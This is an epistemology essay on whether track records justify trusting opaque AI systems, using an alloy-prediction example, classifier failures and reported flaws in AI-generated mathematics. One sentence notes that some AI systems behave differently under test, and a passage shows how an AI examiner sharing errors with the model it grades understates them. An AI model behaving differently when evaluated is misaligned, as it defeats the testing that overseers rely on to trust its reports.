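He leaves open whether a process can extend over more than one individual, as when a listener believes a speaker. If a process could include the alloy system, differences inside the system might place the alloys under different processes after all. Lyons notes that a birdwatcher might use seven features to identify blue jays and only two for crows, and he would count these as different processes. The system may similarly use many more features for two-metal alloys than for six-metal ones, but nobody can tell, because it is opaque. There would then be a correct type, and the engineer wouldn't know which. Although Olsson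 would not count this as an objection to reliabilism, which he takes to define justification without offering a way to detect it, the engineer still has to make a decision.

Each of these philosophers assumes that some type would give the right verdict. Baker-Hytch (2018), in *Complexly Based Beliefs and the Generality Problem for Reliabilism*, denies this for beliefs that rest on many pieces of evidence. In his fictional example, a historian concludes that a king freed a people from slavery, based on a later chronicle, coins that thank the king, a complaint that he gave away the kingdom's most valuable commodities, and a pamphlet that calls the slaves commodities. The conclusion looks well supported, but the type "inferring the best explanation" also includes a lot of bad reasoning, and a type limited to exactly this combination of evidence may never occur again. An engineer who only reads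 the screen avoids this difficulty, but she would face it if she also weighed a metallurgist's doubts and the maintenance log.

### Measuring reliability over similar cases

A reliabilist can also keep the process type broad and count only some of its cases. Conee and Feldman themselves treat choosing a type and choosing the situations in which to measure its reliability as two tasks. For the second, they borrow William Alston's answer, which is to use a wide range of situations of the sort people typically encounter. AI systems give a reason to use a narrower range.

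A user who cannot see a photograph may believe an image classifier that reports a dog in it. The developers may have measured an accuracy above 90% on pictures they held back from training. But the possible inputs include every arrangement of pixels, many of them meaningless static, and a classifier usually cannot answer "none of these". Tiny changes to a meaningful picture can also cause errors. One classifier labelled a slightly altered picture of a yellow bus as an ostrich.

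For the classifiers of the late 2010s, even counting only realistic pictures wasn't enough. In 2019, Michael Alcorn and colleagues tested one on vehicles in many positions. It recognized a school bus and a motor scooter with full confidence in their usual positions, but it mistook an overturned bus for a snowplow and a scooter doing a wheelie for a parachute. It misclassified 97% of the possible poses.

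Yet people seem able to learn what is in an ordinary photograph from such a system. If they can, reliability over all possible inputs isn't what matters. A narrower type won't give a better reliability figure either, because the rules of Comesaña, Olsson and Lyons all assign a broad type to a user who simply believes the output, and Beebe's rule makes reliability the same as truth. The remaining option is to keep the broad type and measure its reliability over cases similar to the present one.

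If a sceptic reversed this argument and concluded that nobody gets justified beliefs from these systems because they are unreliable, the same reasoning would rule out much of perception. Some young birds, for example, recognize their parents by a red spot on the beak. This works well in the nest, although a cardboard cut-out could fool them.

In 2018, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru published measurements of how accurately commercial programs told men from women in photographs of faces. Accuracy was about 99% for white men and fell to 65.3% for the worst-served group. In a population with equal numbers of both, the average would be about 82%, which matches neither group's accuracy. If only similar faces count toward the program's reliability, as proposed, a user can be justified in believing the program about a white man but not about someone from the worst-served group.

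The proposal also restricts the cases by content. A classifier may recognize hammers well and printers badly, and a user who reads "hammer" needs to know how reliable the classifier is for hammers. The count should therefore include the cases in which the system gave this answer and the cases in which it should have given it.

Suppose the system predicted "hold" for 60 of the firm's 100 four-metal alloys and was wrong about ten, and predicted "crack" for the other 40 and was wrong about two. For an engineer who reads "hold", the relevant cases are those 60 alloys and the two that held despite a "crack" prediction. The system was wrong about 12 of these 62, so its reliability is 81%, not the 88% it has across all 100 alloys. But the two alloys wrongly predicted to crack seem out of place here, because she wants to know how often "hold" is wrong, which is ten times in 60, or 17%.

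A narrow range could make a bad method look good. Under the proposal, the range must therefore be reasonably large, and nobody may choose it by looking for cases where the method succeeds. The person who adds instead of multiplying gets 2 × 2 right, but she gets the other eight products of two whole numbers from 1 to 3 wrong.

The success must also not be a matter of luck. David Henderson and Terry Horgan imagine Fortuna, who saw her first barn yesterday. It was yellow, so she now takes every yellow building for a barn. She happens to be in a district full of fake barns, where the real barns are all yellow and nothing else is. Her judgments there are always right, but hardly justified. A system that succeeds on cases like its training data isn't lucky in this way, because its developers adjusted it until it got such cases right. It is less clear whether the alloy system would be lucky if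 it turned out to be right about six-metal alloys, which its developers never used to adjust it.

Peter Graham instead proposes measuring a process's reliability in normal circumstances, meaning those in which it acquired its function. For an AI system, these could be the training data or the uses its designers had in mind. But training data often leave out normal cases, as a collection of mostly white men's faces does, and designers can be too ambitious. The alloy firm presumably meant its system for all alloys, but that intention isn't evidence of how reliable the system is with six metals.

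### Who decides what is similar

The engineer therefore has to say which tested alloys are similar to hers. A common method is to add up the differences between two inputs in each variable. Here are her alloy and two others, with the percentage of each metal:

| Alloy | Iron | Nickel | Chromium | Cobalt | Molybdenum | Vanadium |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hers | 60 | 20 | 15 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
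| A | 62 | 20 | 15 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 17 | 17 | 17 | 17 | 16 | 16 |

Her alloy differs from A by 4 points and from B by 92. By this measure, it is practically a four-metal alloy, and she can use the figure of 88%. If she classifies the alloy by its number of metals instead, it belongs with B, and she has no figure to use.

Small additions can matter a great deal in an alloy, so she might weight the differences. In 2017, Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell used the formula

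d(x, y) = Σ |xₖ − yₖ| / mₖ

where mₖ is the typical variation of variable k, or more exactly its median distance from its own median. The firm can't apply this to its record. Its 2,000 alloys contain 2.3 metals on average, so if it chooses from thirty metals, at least 26 of them are absent from more than half of the alloys. For each of those metals mₖ is zero, and the engineer would have to divide by zero.

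She could choose other weights, but she would be guessing. She needs a measure on which alloys are similar when their predictions are similarly accurate, and which alloys those are depends partly on Q. Alloys that look alike to her may differ in this respect, just as the classifier labelled the altered picture an ostrich although a person could still plainly see a bus.

The firm could use the system itself to measure how similar alloys are. The system turns each alloy into a long list of numbers before making a prediction, and the firm could calculate which alloys get similar lists. But this measure would reflect the system's mistakes. A classifier that mistakes an overturned bus for a snowplow has probably given the bus numbers close to those of real snowplows, which it may recognize very well. Anyone who used that closeness to choose the range of cases would judge the mistaken label by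 the classifier's success rate on snowplows.

The firm would do better to test measures against its record. It could use half of the 2,000 alloys to find a measure of distance from the two-metal alloys along which errors become more frequent, then check whether the pattern holds in the other half. The number of metals in an alloy would probably pass this test. Because the choice could fail on the second half, the firm wouldn't simply be picking out the cases in which the system succeeds. However, it can only test differences among the alloys in its record, none of which has six metals.

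### When the firm updates the system

The choice of type matters in practice when the firm retrains the system on new alloys. The screen looks the same, but the system now calculates with different numbers, and it may no longer sort alloys by exactly the same Q. The engineer has to decide whether the record of 2,000 predictions still applies to the new version.

By Comesaña's rule, the record carries over from one version to the next if her evidence is only that "the system" predicts "hold". People who describe her as going by the computer would presumably agree. Lyons's rule is about human cognition, and her own steps haven't changed. If someone extended it to the machine, the answer would depend on what counts as the same steps, since both versions may multiply and add in the same order but with different numbers. Measuring reliability over similar alloys doesn't settle the matter either,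 because it compares alloys, not versions. But a shared name can't be enough, because the firm could then install a program that tossed a coin and still advertise 98%.

It seems better to ask how far the two versions agree. Every prediction is either "hold" or "crack", so wherever the versions differ, exactly one of them is right. If the old version is wrong about a share e of some group of alloys, and the new version disagrees with it about a share d, then the new version's error rate must lie between |e − d| and e + d. A new screen layout changes no predictions, so d is zero and the whole record carries over. (Whether an old record still holds after the world has changed is a separate question.)

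Suppose the firm runs both versions on the recipes for 10,000 new two-metal alloys, and the versions disagree about 50. If the old version's 1% error rate holds for these alloys too, the firm can work out, without casting any of them, that the new version is wrong between 0.5% and 1.5% of the time.

The firm has to make this comparison separately for each kind of alloy. If the versions disagree about 60 of the 2,000 alloys in the record, the new version's overall error rate is at most 5%. But if all 60 have four metals, the new version is wrong about at least 48 of the 100 four-metal alloys, while the old one was wrong about 12. The firm knows how these alloys behaved, so it can count the new version's errors directly, although the count is weak evidence of reliability if the firm used the same alloys for the retraining.

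The firm may also have a record of its own retraining. If the last ten versions all had error rates below 3%, that is some reason to expect the same of the next one. The relevant type is then "versions that this retraining procedure produces", and its record covers only the kinds of alloy on which the firm tested those versions.

There is no e to start from for six-metal alloys. Both versions may predict that the engineer's alloy will hold, but they learned from much of the same data and could easily make the same mistake.

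## Collecting a record: independent checks, sample size and circular testing

The firm's error rates are only as reliable as the track record they are calculated from. A prediction belongs in that record if the system made it before it had access to the answer, the firm would have kept it however it turned out, and the firm learned the truth through an independent check, meaning one that doesn't rely on the system.

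In October 2025 the OpenAI manager Kevin Weil announced that the language model GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. According to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*, Thomas Bloom, who runs a website listing these problems, replied that "open" on his site means only that he doesn't know of a solution. GPT-5 had found published solutions he had missed. This was useful as a literature search, but it was no evidence of how often GPT-5 could prove something new. To keep entrants from finding existing solutions, the organizers of First Proof, a test from early 2026, chose ten research problems they had solved themselves and kept the solutions encrypted until the entries were in. Scientific American reported that experts were questioning several credible-looking entries almost as soon as the organizers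 decrypted the answers.

Selection can distort a record without any dishonesty. Suppose the alloy laboratory discarded 100 castings as faulty, and 60 of them had contradicted the system's predictions. If those castings were sound, the system made 100 errors in 2,100 predictions, an error rate of 4.8% rather than 2%. The laboratory can avoid this by deciding which castings to discard before anyone sees the predictions. It also has to cast alloys that are predicted to crack, because otherwise it would never discover when those predictions were wrong. And since some AI systems behave differently under test, the tests should resemble ordinary use.

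### The gauge that confirms itself

Process reliabilism has trouble explaining the seemingly obvious need for an independent check. In *Reliabilism Leveled* (2000), Jonathan Vogel describes a driver, Roxanne, who believes whatever her petrol gauge shows. The gauge is reliable, but she has no evidence that it is. When it reads "full", she believes both that it reads "full" and that the tank is full, and so concludes that the gauge is right this time. After doing this many times, she infers that the gauge is reliable, without ever having looked in the tank.

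Philosophers call this bootstrapping. Each step seems to meet the reliabilist's conditions, since her eyesight and the gauge are both reliable and she draws obvious conclusions from what she believes. But hardly anyone thinks she has learned that the gauge works.

William Alston had described a wider version of the difficulty in *Epistemic Circularity* (1986). Anyone who argues from past successes that sense perception is reliable must already rely on perception to establish those successes. The argument isn't circular in the ordinary sense, because its conclusion is not among its premises, and Alston thought it could still justify its conclusion if perception is in fact reliable. But a crystal gazer could defend her crystal ball in the same way, so the argument doesn't help us decide which sources to trust.

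One reply is to require that Roxanne have some reason to trust the gauge before she uses it. This would stop the bootstrapping, but applying the same rule to eyesight and memory would leave people with nothing to start from.

Hilary Kornblith's reply leaves reliabilism unchanged. As Weatherson (2012) explains in *The Temporal Generality Problem*, Kornblith assesses the whole sequence, from looking at the gauge to concluding that it is accurate. That method, testing a device by looking at it and trusting it, is unreliable.

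Weatherson thinks a reliabilist should say this, and that it leads to a new problem. Roxanne's conclusion results from a long, unreliable process and also from a short, reliable one, the deduction from her two beliefs. Reliabilism then seems to make the conclusion both justified and unjustified. To avoid this, the reliabilist would have to call the deduction unreliable, and ruling out only conclusions about the gauge would not be enough. Roxanne could also conclude that either the gauge is accurate or it will snow tomorrow, which follows just as well from her beliefs and is just as suspicious.

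Michael Titelbaum's 2010 reply is more useful to someone collecting a record. He argued that bootstrapping is faulty because it is a "no-lose" investigation, one that could not have counted against the gauge whatever the gauge was like. Suppose the firm grades each of its ten systems by comparing that system's predictions with themselves. All ten score 2,000 out of 2,000, including the nine that are right only 60% of the time. Even the good system's score is wrong, because it should be 1,960. An engineer who picked one of the ten at random had a one in ten chance of picking the good one. The perfect score doesn't change that chance, because a bad system was certain to get the same score. This explanation doesn't depend on where her process begins or ends.

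Loading an alloy is a real test because the alloy can crack after the system predicted it would hold. The person watching relies on her eyesight, which Alston would say she can't defend without circularity. But her eyesight doesn't depend on Q, and everyone involved already trusts it.

### A second model as the examiner

No firm would openly grade a system against itself. It might, however, save on castings by having a second model grade the first. If the first model is wrong about a share e of the alloys, the second is wrong about a share g, and both are wrong together about a share b, then the second model will mark as errors a share of

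e + g − 2b

because, as with two versions of the system, the models disagree exactly when one of them is wrong. Take the four-metal alloys, where the system is wrong 12% of the time, and suppose the examiner is also wrong 12% of the time. If their errors are unrelated, they are both wrong about 1.4% of the alloys, and the examiner reports an error rate of 21%. If they learned from the same data and share ten errors in every hundred alloys, it reports 4%. The second figure is the dangerous one, and nobody can tell which situation they are in without loading some alloys.

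Mathematicians have met this problem with proofs. For *An equidistribution conjecture for quotient-closed and submodule-closed subcategories* (2026), the author had several AI systems review the arguments independently, and they missed gaps in two cases. The gaps came to light on the second day of an attempt to rewrite the paper in a form that a computer could check mechanically. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes a draft proof of the Manin constant conjecture, a problem in number theory that had been open for more than 55 years. Twelve rounds of checks with three recent AI models found no error, and then an AI checker called OSVerify found one. If each round had had an independent 30% chance of catching the error, all twelve would have missed it only 1.4% of the time. Either the error was very hard to see, or the twelve rounds were far from twelve separate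 opinions. (The case is known because somebody eventually found the error, so it can't show how often this happens.)

An AI examiner can also be too harsh. GPT-5.6 Sol called one of OpenAI's published results "a serious hallucination" when a mathematician asked about it, as she recounts in Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026). The exchange didn't settle whether the proof was right. An AI reviewer is most useful when it points to a particular error, because a person can then check it, and much less useful when it reports none.

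### When the truth comes in

How good a record can be depends on what the system predicts:

| When people can check the prediction | Example | What the firm can put in its record |
| --- | --- | --- |
| At once | A sample holds under load | The result |
| Later | A part lasts twenty years | Nothing final for twenty years, unless the part breaks |
| Only with another opaque system | An alloy too costly to cast would hold | Agreement between two models |
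| Never | A part that the firm melted down would have held | Nothing |

Predictions that take years to check bias the record, because failures show up before successes. If the firm sells 1,000 parts that the system expects to last twenty years, and ten break in the first two years, then the only predictions settled so far are the ten that were wrong. Scoring only those ten would be as misleading as counting the other 990 as successes. The firm could instead score the system on shorter-term predictions, such as whether a part will last two years, since it will probably have replaced the system before the twenty-year results are in.

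A long record on questions of the first kind doesn't by itself justify trusting the system on the others. The 2,000 loaded samples are direct evidence only about its predictions for samples under load, and somebody would have to argue separately that a system good at those is also good at predicting twenty years of wear.

### Proofs that a computer can check

Mathematics is the most favourable case, because people can check some proofs immediately and completely. They use a proof assistant such as Lean, a language for writing theorems and proofs so that a computer can verify every step. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) notes that the checking program is deliberately small so that people can audit it. The check is the same whether a mathematician or an opaque system wrote the proof, so a reader of a checked proof doesn't need the system's track record, just as the engineer wouldn't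 need it for an alloy she had already tested under load.

However, Lean checks only that the formal statement follows from its assumptions. Someone still has to check that the statement means what the theorem was supposed to mean. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* describes a formal result in kinetic theory about a class of functions. Lean accepted the result because it was true, but a human reviewer noticed that the class contained only the zero function. In a cruder kind of failure, an audit of 44 proofs that Lean had accepted rejected 19 because they used a placeholder that makes Lean assume the result.

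Careful people make such mistakes too. For *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026), researchers wrote formal versions of theorems from 50 papers and reviewed them by hand. AI audits then found mistakes in 11 of the 50, and the researchers confirmed and corrected them. They also report that FormalConjectures, a public collection of 3,604 formal statements, had accepted 511 such corrections by October 2026.

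The part people still have to read is much shorter than the proof. *LeanReviewBench* (2026) describes a project on Brownian motion in which 227 linked items lie behind the main theorem, and a software tool picked out 14 whose meaning somebody has to check. The independent check therefore uses software to verify the reasoning and leaves people a few pages of definitions. People can check these because they use concepts that mathematicians already have, whereas the alloy system offers nothing comparable to read.

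### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* announced a collection of results from an unreleased model. The collection had 722 manuscripts on 372 problems, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). OpenAI said it had formalized "many of the proofs" in Lean. Roughly 42% of the main results have a Lean formalization, according to notes in OpenAI's public repository cited in *Studying proof data with proof theory* (2026). OpenAI warned that some of the other results could contain errors.

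The first errors turned up within a day. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error, which invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two used. It also revised 14 others, in some cases repairing proofs or correcting statements. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, went through 30 manuscripts in his field and found seven relevant and only one formally verified.

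More findings followed in the autumn. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* reports that OSVerify found a nontrivial mistake in each of eleven OpenAI preprints, including one on the Kakeya conjecture in four dimensions, which the October release also covers. Experts confirmed the mistakes, which OpenAI's own review had missed, but the main conclusions survived revision. *LeanReviewBench* points to a manuscript in OpenAI's collection whose theorem requires a two-dimensional object, a requirement missing from the Lean version. OpenAI's documentation acknowledges the omission.

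Two other OpenAI announcements show how much can depend on comparing formal mathematics with informal mathematics. In September the company published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, together with a Lean proof. A team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge found that the Lean proof did not correspond to the argument in the paper. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen still expects the Lean code to contain a correct solution, and that OpenAI thinks its models may have found two different proofs. If so, a computer has checked the theorem but not the argument in the paper. In October OpenAI announced that it had solved part of another famous problem by proving that Yang–Mills theory, which underlies particle physics, exists. Peter Woit of Columbia University argues in *The Yang-Mills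 Publicity Stunt* that the Lean code proves a weak form of existence, which the official description of the problem explicitly excludes.

These reports don't support a single error rate, because their counts measure different things. The 0.4% rate (three withdrawals out of 722) includes only fatal errors found within a day, while the 100% rate (eleven out of eleven) includes repairable mistakes. One sign error also led to all three withdrawals, so the manuscripts don't fail independently.

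The larger difficulty is selection. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that OpenAI posed roughly 4,000 problems to the model and published the results it judged significant enough. If the model also produced hundreds of confident but faulty proofs that OpenAI's reviewers threw out, the published record would show how reliable the model and the reviewers are together, and a mathematician using the model alone could not rely on it. Before the release, AGMAI, a panel of mathematicians that OpenAI consulted, recommended in *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) that laboratories state how many problems of comparable difficulty their models failed to solve and how they chose the problems. OpenAI did release statistics on the problems it attempted, but Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute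 of Technology wants it to publish the unsolved problems themselves, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026).

The formally checked 42% don't tell readers much about the rest either. They are probably not a random sample, since *Studying proof data with proof theory* warns that long proofs break more often, which leaves collections of surviving formal proofs weighted towards short ones. It would be better to pick a hundred of the unchecked results at random and pay experts to examine each one. Readers would then know how many of the hundred were correct, but would still have to decide how far to trust a sample of that size.

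### What a count can show

Suppose a system makes no errors in n independent trials. If its true error rate were p, the chance of such a clean run would be (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives approximately

p ≈ 3/n

which statisticians call the rule of three. After 300 trials without an error, the 95% upper bound on the error rate is about 1%. The bound means that if the true rate were any higher, a record this clean would come up less than 5% of the time. Small records show surprisingly little. With ten clean trials, the exact bound is 26%.

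The alloy system has made 40 errors in 2,000 predictions, so the engineer needs a formula that allows for errors. Hoeffding's inequality, which holds for any true error rate, gives an upper bound, at confidence 1 − δ, of

k/n + √( ln(1/δ) / 2n )

where k is the number of errors. For k = 40, n = 2,000 and δ = 0.05, the second term is 2.7 percentage points, so the bound is about 4.7%. This is more cautious than it needs to be, because the formula makes no use of the fact that the observed rate is low. The exact binomial bound, which Charles Clopper and Egon Pearson devised in 1934, is the value of p at which 40 or fewer errors in 2,000 trials would have a probability of exactly 5%. It comes to about 2.6%.

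The same calculation for each kind of alloy gives the engineer more useful figures:

| Metals in the alloy | Checked | Wrong | Error rate | Exact 95% upper bound |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two | 1,500 | 15 | 1% | 1.5% |
| Three | 400 | 13 | 3.25% | 5.1% |
| Four | 100 | 12 | 12% | 19% |
| Six | 0 | 0 | None | 100% |
| All checked alloys | 2,000 | 40 | 2% | 2.6% |

A narrower process type fits her alloy better but leaves fewer trials for estimating its reliability. For four metals, the record is still consistent with an error rate of nearly one in five.

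All these bounds assume that future cases come from the same distribution as the checked ones. The 2.6% bound holds only for someone whose questions have the same mix of alloys as the record. The assumption fails completely for six metals, and the consequences of that are a separate problem.

The trials must also be independent. If the firm's 300 error-free tests covered only 30 recipes, each in ten nearly identical versions, the versions of a recipe might succeed or fail together. OpenAI's sign error, for example, made three manuscripts fail together. In the worst case, the firm has only 30 independent trials, and the bound on the error rate rises from 1% to nearly 10%.

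The bounds also apply only to a system that the firm chose before counting errors. Suppose it tried all ten of its systems on the same 2,000 alloys and kept the one with the fewest errors. Part of that system's lead may be luck. To be 95% confident about the chosen system, the firm can divide δ by ten, which raises the Hoeffding bound from 4.7% to 5.6%. This increase is modest, but it grows with every variant the developers tried, and they would have to remember how many there were.

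### Failures too rare to test for

For some purposes an error rate of 1% is far too high. Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini considered the extreme case in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993). Aviation authorities wanted the most critical computer systems in airliners to fail catastrophically less than once in a billion hours of flight. By the rule of three, engineers would need three billion hours of testing, or about 340,000 years, without a failure to support that claim with 95% confidence. Testing a thousand copies at once would take about 340 years.

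Littlewood and Strigini also asked what someone should believe after a clean record of ordinary length. They used Bayes' theorem, which tells a person how to revise a probability in the light of new evidence. If she starts with no strong opinion about the failure rate and sees the system run for t hours without failing, the probability that it will run for another s hours without failing is

t / (t + s)

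So after a thousand clean hours, she can be only 50% confident of another thousand. Her confidence that the system will last a billion hours is about one in a million. Better testing methods can't improve these figures much, because a clean record rules out so little.

The alloy firm would meet the same limit long before it reached a billion. Suppose it makes a part that may fail in only one case in a million. To confirm that the system is reliable enough, the firm would have to load three million alloys without one wrong "hold", which would cost €3 billion at €1,000 a test. Testing can't confirm such extreme reliability, though it can quickly refute it, as the 40 errors in the firm's actual record do here.

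Using a second system as a backup can reduce the testing needed if the two systems fail independently. Two programs that each fail once in a thousand cases will fail together once in a million if their failures are unrelated, and checking each program's failure rate takes only a few thousand tests. But John Knight and Nancy Leveson showed in 1986 that failures can be related even when programmers work separately. They gave one specification to 27 programmers and ran the resulting programs on a million inputs. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have by chance. Without assuming independence, establishing that two systems fail together only once in a million cases again requires watching them for millions of cases.

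Littlewood and Strigini accepted that engineers have evidence besides tests, such as the quality of the development process, experience with similar products and formal proofs about the program. They judged that this evidence could strengthen a case somewhat, but not by the factor of many thousands that was missing. Less of this evidence is available for an opaque system. Engineers who wrote flight software could read it and argue that a certain kind of failure was impossible, but nobody can argue that about Q.

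## Why a record inside the training range does not settle reliability outside it

The bounds on the alloy system's error rate hold only for alloys like those the firm has loaded, which had two, three or four metals. We can suppose that the system's training data also covered only these kinds of alloy, so they are its training range. The engineer's six-metal alloy is outside that range, and she wants to know whether 2,000 results from inside it are evidence about what happens outside.

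Two hypotheses make the question exact:

- Hypothesis A: the system has the error rates in the firm's table for alloys of up to four metals, and it is wrong about 12% of alloys with more.
- Hypothesis B: the system has the same error rates for alloys of up to four metals, but with more metals it does no better than a coin toss.

By Bayes' theorem, the engineer should multiply her initial odds on A against B by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the record if A is true divided by its probability if B is true:

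P(A | record) / P(B | record) = P(A) / P(B) × P(record | A) / P(record | B)

If the true error rates for two, three and four metals are 1%, 3.25% and 12%, the probability of exactly 15, 13 and 12 errors is about 0.14%. Both hypotheses include these three rates, so the record has a probability of 0.14% on each of them. The likelihood ratio is 1, and the engineer's odds stay where they were:

| Her probability for A before seeing the record | After seeing it | Chance that a six-metal prediction is wrong |
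| --- | --- | --- |
| 95% | 95% | 14% |
| 50% | 50% | 31% |
| 20% | 20% | 42% |

A longer record of the same kind would not help. Even if the firm loaded every possible alloy of up to four metals, the ratio would still be 1. But ten correct predictions in a row about six-metal alloys would favour A by about 285 to 1.

The error rate in the table climbs from 1% to 3.25% to 12%, multiplying by about three and a half with each extra metal. At that rate, the system would be no better than chance by six metals. This gives the engineer a good reason to worry, but the likelihoods don't favour this forecast over one in which the climb stops at four metals, because both predict the same record. The worry depends on a prior belief that error rates change smoothly and are unlikely to level off exactly where the firm stopped testing.

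### Grue again

Goodman's riddle still applies when the engineer generalizes about the system instead of about alloys with Q, because predictions can have grue-like predicates too. We can call a prediction "trulse" if it is true and concerns an alloy of up to four metals, or is false and concerns an alloy of more than four. Of the 2,000 predictions in the record, 1,960 were true, and the same 1,960 were trulse. She will expect the six-metal prediction to be right if she projects "true" and wrong if she projects "trulse".

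Goodman would tell the engineer to project "true" because it is better entrenched than "trulse". "Reliable" is also well entrenched, but people mostly use it for things that are reliable within limits. They call a kitchen scale reliable even if it only works up to five kilograms. So the well entrenched predicate here is probably "reliable for cases like the tested ones". The engineer can project that predicate to another two-metal alloy, but it leaves open what happens with an alloy of six metals.

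A person can dismiss grue as a philosopher's invention and still take hypothesis B seriously. Nobody can give a reason why emeralds first examined after time t should be blue, but a trained system might get worse at the edge of its training range because nothing in its training corrected its mistakes about larger alloys. Systems with excellent records have failed this way.

### A metallurgist with the same record

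If a metallurgist had made the same 2,000 predictions with the same 40 errors, most people would trust her judgment of the six-metal alloy more than the system's. Her record has the same likelihood ratio of 1, so if they are right to trust her more, they must have better prior reasons to expect her accuracy to continue.

They could get such reasons from other people. Suppose the firm has moved forty metallurgists from four-metal to six-metal alloys, and 36 of them stayed about as accurate as before, while the other four did no better than chance. The firm can then reasonably be about 90% confident that the next one will stay accurate too, which puts the chance of an error at about 16%. (This is also an induction, from forty metallurgists to another, with the same kind of gap.) The strength of the inference depends on how similar metallurgists are. They have the same kind of brain and much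 the same schooling, and they tend to make mistakes that their colleagues recognize. An experienced colleague also knows roughly when a metallurgist is guessing.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, give a reason not to count AI systems in this group. They call an intelligence familiar to the degree that it thinks as we do. It is outwardly familiar if it behaves like us in tasks that need intelligence, and inwardly familiar if it does so by the same mechanisms. A dog's intelligence is more familiar to us than an octopus's, but even an octopus has a body, finds its way around and looks for food. An AI system shares none of this with us, and they call it the strangest intelligence people have met. They expect it to combine superhuman and subhuman abilities, even within a single field, in patterns that don't occur in people.

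One of their examples is intelligence tests, on which language models can score above the human average. In people, a high score may go with a wider set of abilities (critics dispute even this), but we can't assume that a correlation found in humans holds for a language model. The engineer's case is similar, though she wants to generalize from some alloys to others, not from puzzles to life in general. Metallurgists who succeed with four metals may also tend to succeed with six, but the engineer has no evidence that the same is true of a system that works by Q.

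Chilson and Schwitzgebel support their view with slightly altered pictures that classifiers mislabel, such as a picture of a bus labelled an ostrich. Andrew Ilyas and colleagues found in 2019 that the classifiers were responding consistently to features of the pictures that people don't notice, though some critics took such errors as proof that classifiers had never learned the concepts. Chilson and Schwitzgebel compare this with flight, which evolved separately in several groups of animals. Because their wings differ, these animals fail to fly in different conditions. We should likewise expect a classifier that usually agrees with us, but by other means, to disagree with us in surprising places.

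This argument removes a reason for being confident of A because, if it is right, what we know about people doesn't apply to the system. But it doesn't favour B. Chilson and Schwitzgebel are just as critical of people who see a classifier mistake a strawberry for a toy poodle and conclude that it has no real ability. The system could make an absurd error about a simple alloy and still be better than any metallurgist at complicated ones. The argument also doesn't show where the system will fail.

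The difference depends on the firm's experience with similar reasoners, not on whether the reasoner is human. Chilson and Schwitzgebel mention people who can name the weekday of any date across centuries, and whose other abilities don't follow the usual pattern. If someone's talent for alloys were of that sort, the firm could infer little about them from its experience with forty ordinary metallurgists. And if the firm had watched forty systems similar to the machine go from four metals to six, it would have the same kind of evidence about the next system as it has about the next metallurgist.

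### A system that fails later

The engineer can avoid asking about six-metal alloys, but every prediction she relies on comes later than the record. The record so far is equally probable whether the system will stay accurate on two-metal alloys or will stay accurate only until Friday. She usually has good background reasons to reject the Friday hypothesis, since metals don't change their behaviour and nobody has touched the software. But those reasons come from physics and the maintenance log, and she couldn't get them from the error count.

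Reliability is also hard to define because it can change over time. Beddor (2026) explains in *Reliabilism and its Rivals* that reliabilists have to specify the range of situations over which they measure it. Frise (2017) points out in *The reliability problem for reliabilism* that they rarely specify which dates count. Better instruments have made storm forecasting more accurate, but it might become less accurate if climate change makes the weather more erratic. Whether it is reliable today could depend on whether we count the beliefs people formed a century ago or will form a century from now.

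Frise considers five rules, and a system that fails later shows how they differ. Suppose the system makes 1,000 predictions a year and the engineer believes all of them. For two years 98% are right. Then a supplier changes how it refines its nickel, and from that day the system is right only half the time. Nobody notices, and the firm retires it three years later. If a process must be right at least 90% of the time to count as reliable, the rules give these results:

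| Rule | The process is reliable if | In the first year | A month after the change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Enduring | Its record to date is good enough at every moment from its first use onwards | Unreliable | Unreliable |
| Opportune | Its record up to one special moment is good enough | Reliable if the moment is the end of year two, unreliable if it is the system's retirement | The same as in the first year |
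| Period | Its record within one fixed period is good enough | Reliable if the period is the first two years, unreliable if it is the last three | The same as in the first year |
| Historical | Its record up to the time in question is good enough | Reliable | Reliable |
| Proximate | Its record around the time in question is good enough | Reliable | Unreliable |

Under the enduring rule, a supplier's decision in the third year makes the engineer's beliefs in the first year unjustified. Under the historical rule, the good years keep the average up, so the system still counts as reliable for another 400 predictions, or nearly five months, while being no more accurate than a coin flip. The proximate rule comes closest to what she wants to know, but its "around the time" includes some of the near future, which she can't have checked.

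Frise rejects all of these rules and raises three objections. The first starts from the fact that we are justified in thinking that ordinary perceptual beliefs are justified. If reliabilism is true, it follows that perception is reliable over whatever period counts. If that period includes the distant future, we could conclude that people will not spend most of human history attached to machines that feed them a false reality, because most perceptual beliefs would then be false. But nobody can learn this about the future by thinking about justification. Similarly, an engineer who accepted the enduring rule and was sure that her beliefs were justified could deduce that no supplier would ever ruin the system's record.

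Frise's second objection is that a single belief can make too much difference. If the system has been right about 2,160 of 2,400 alloys, its record is exactly 90%. Under the historical rule, one more error would make every belief the engineer forms this way unjustified, including beliefs about other alloys. The third objection follows from this and applies to the historical and proximate rules, which allow reliability to change. A process whose record keeps crossing the threshold will keep switching between reliable and unreliable. Frise imagines Maria, who watches a sunset and keeps forming the belief that the sun is still setting. Her belief could gain and lose its justification from moment to moment because of what happened to other people, although nothing had changed for her.

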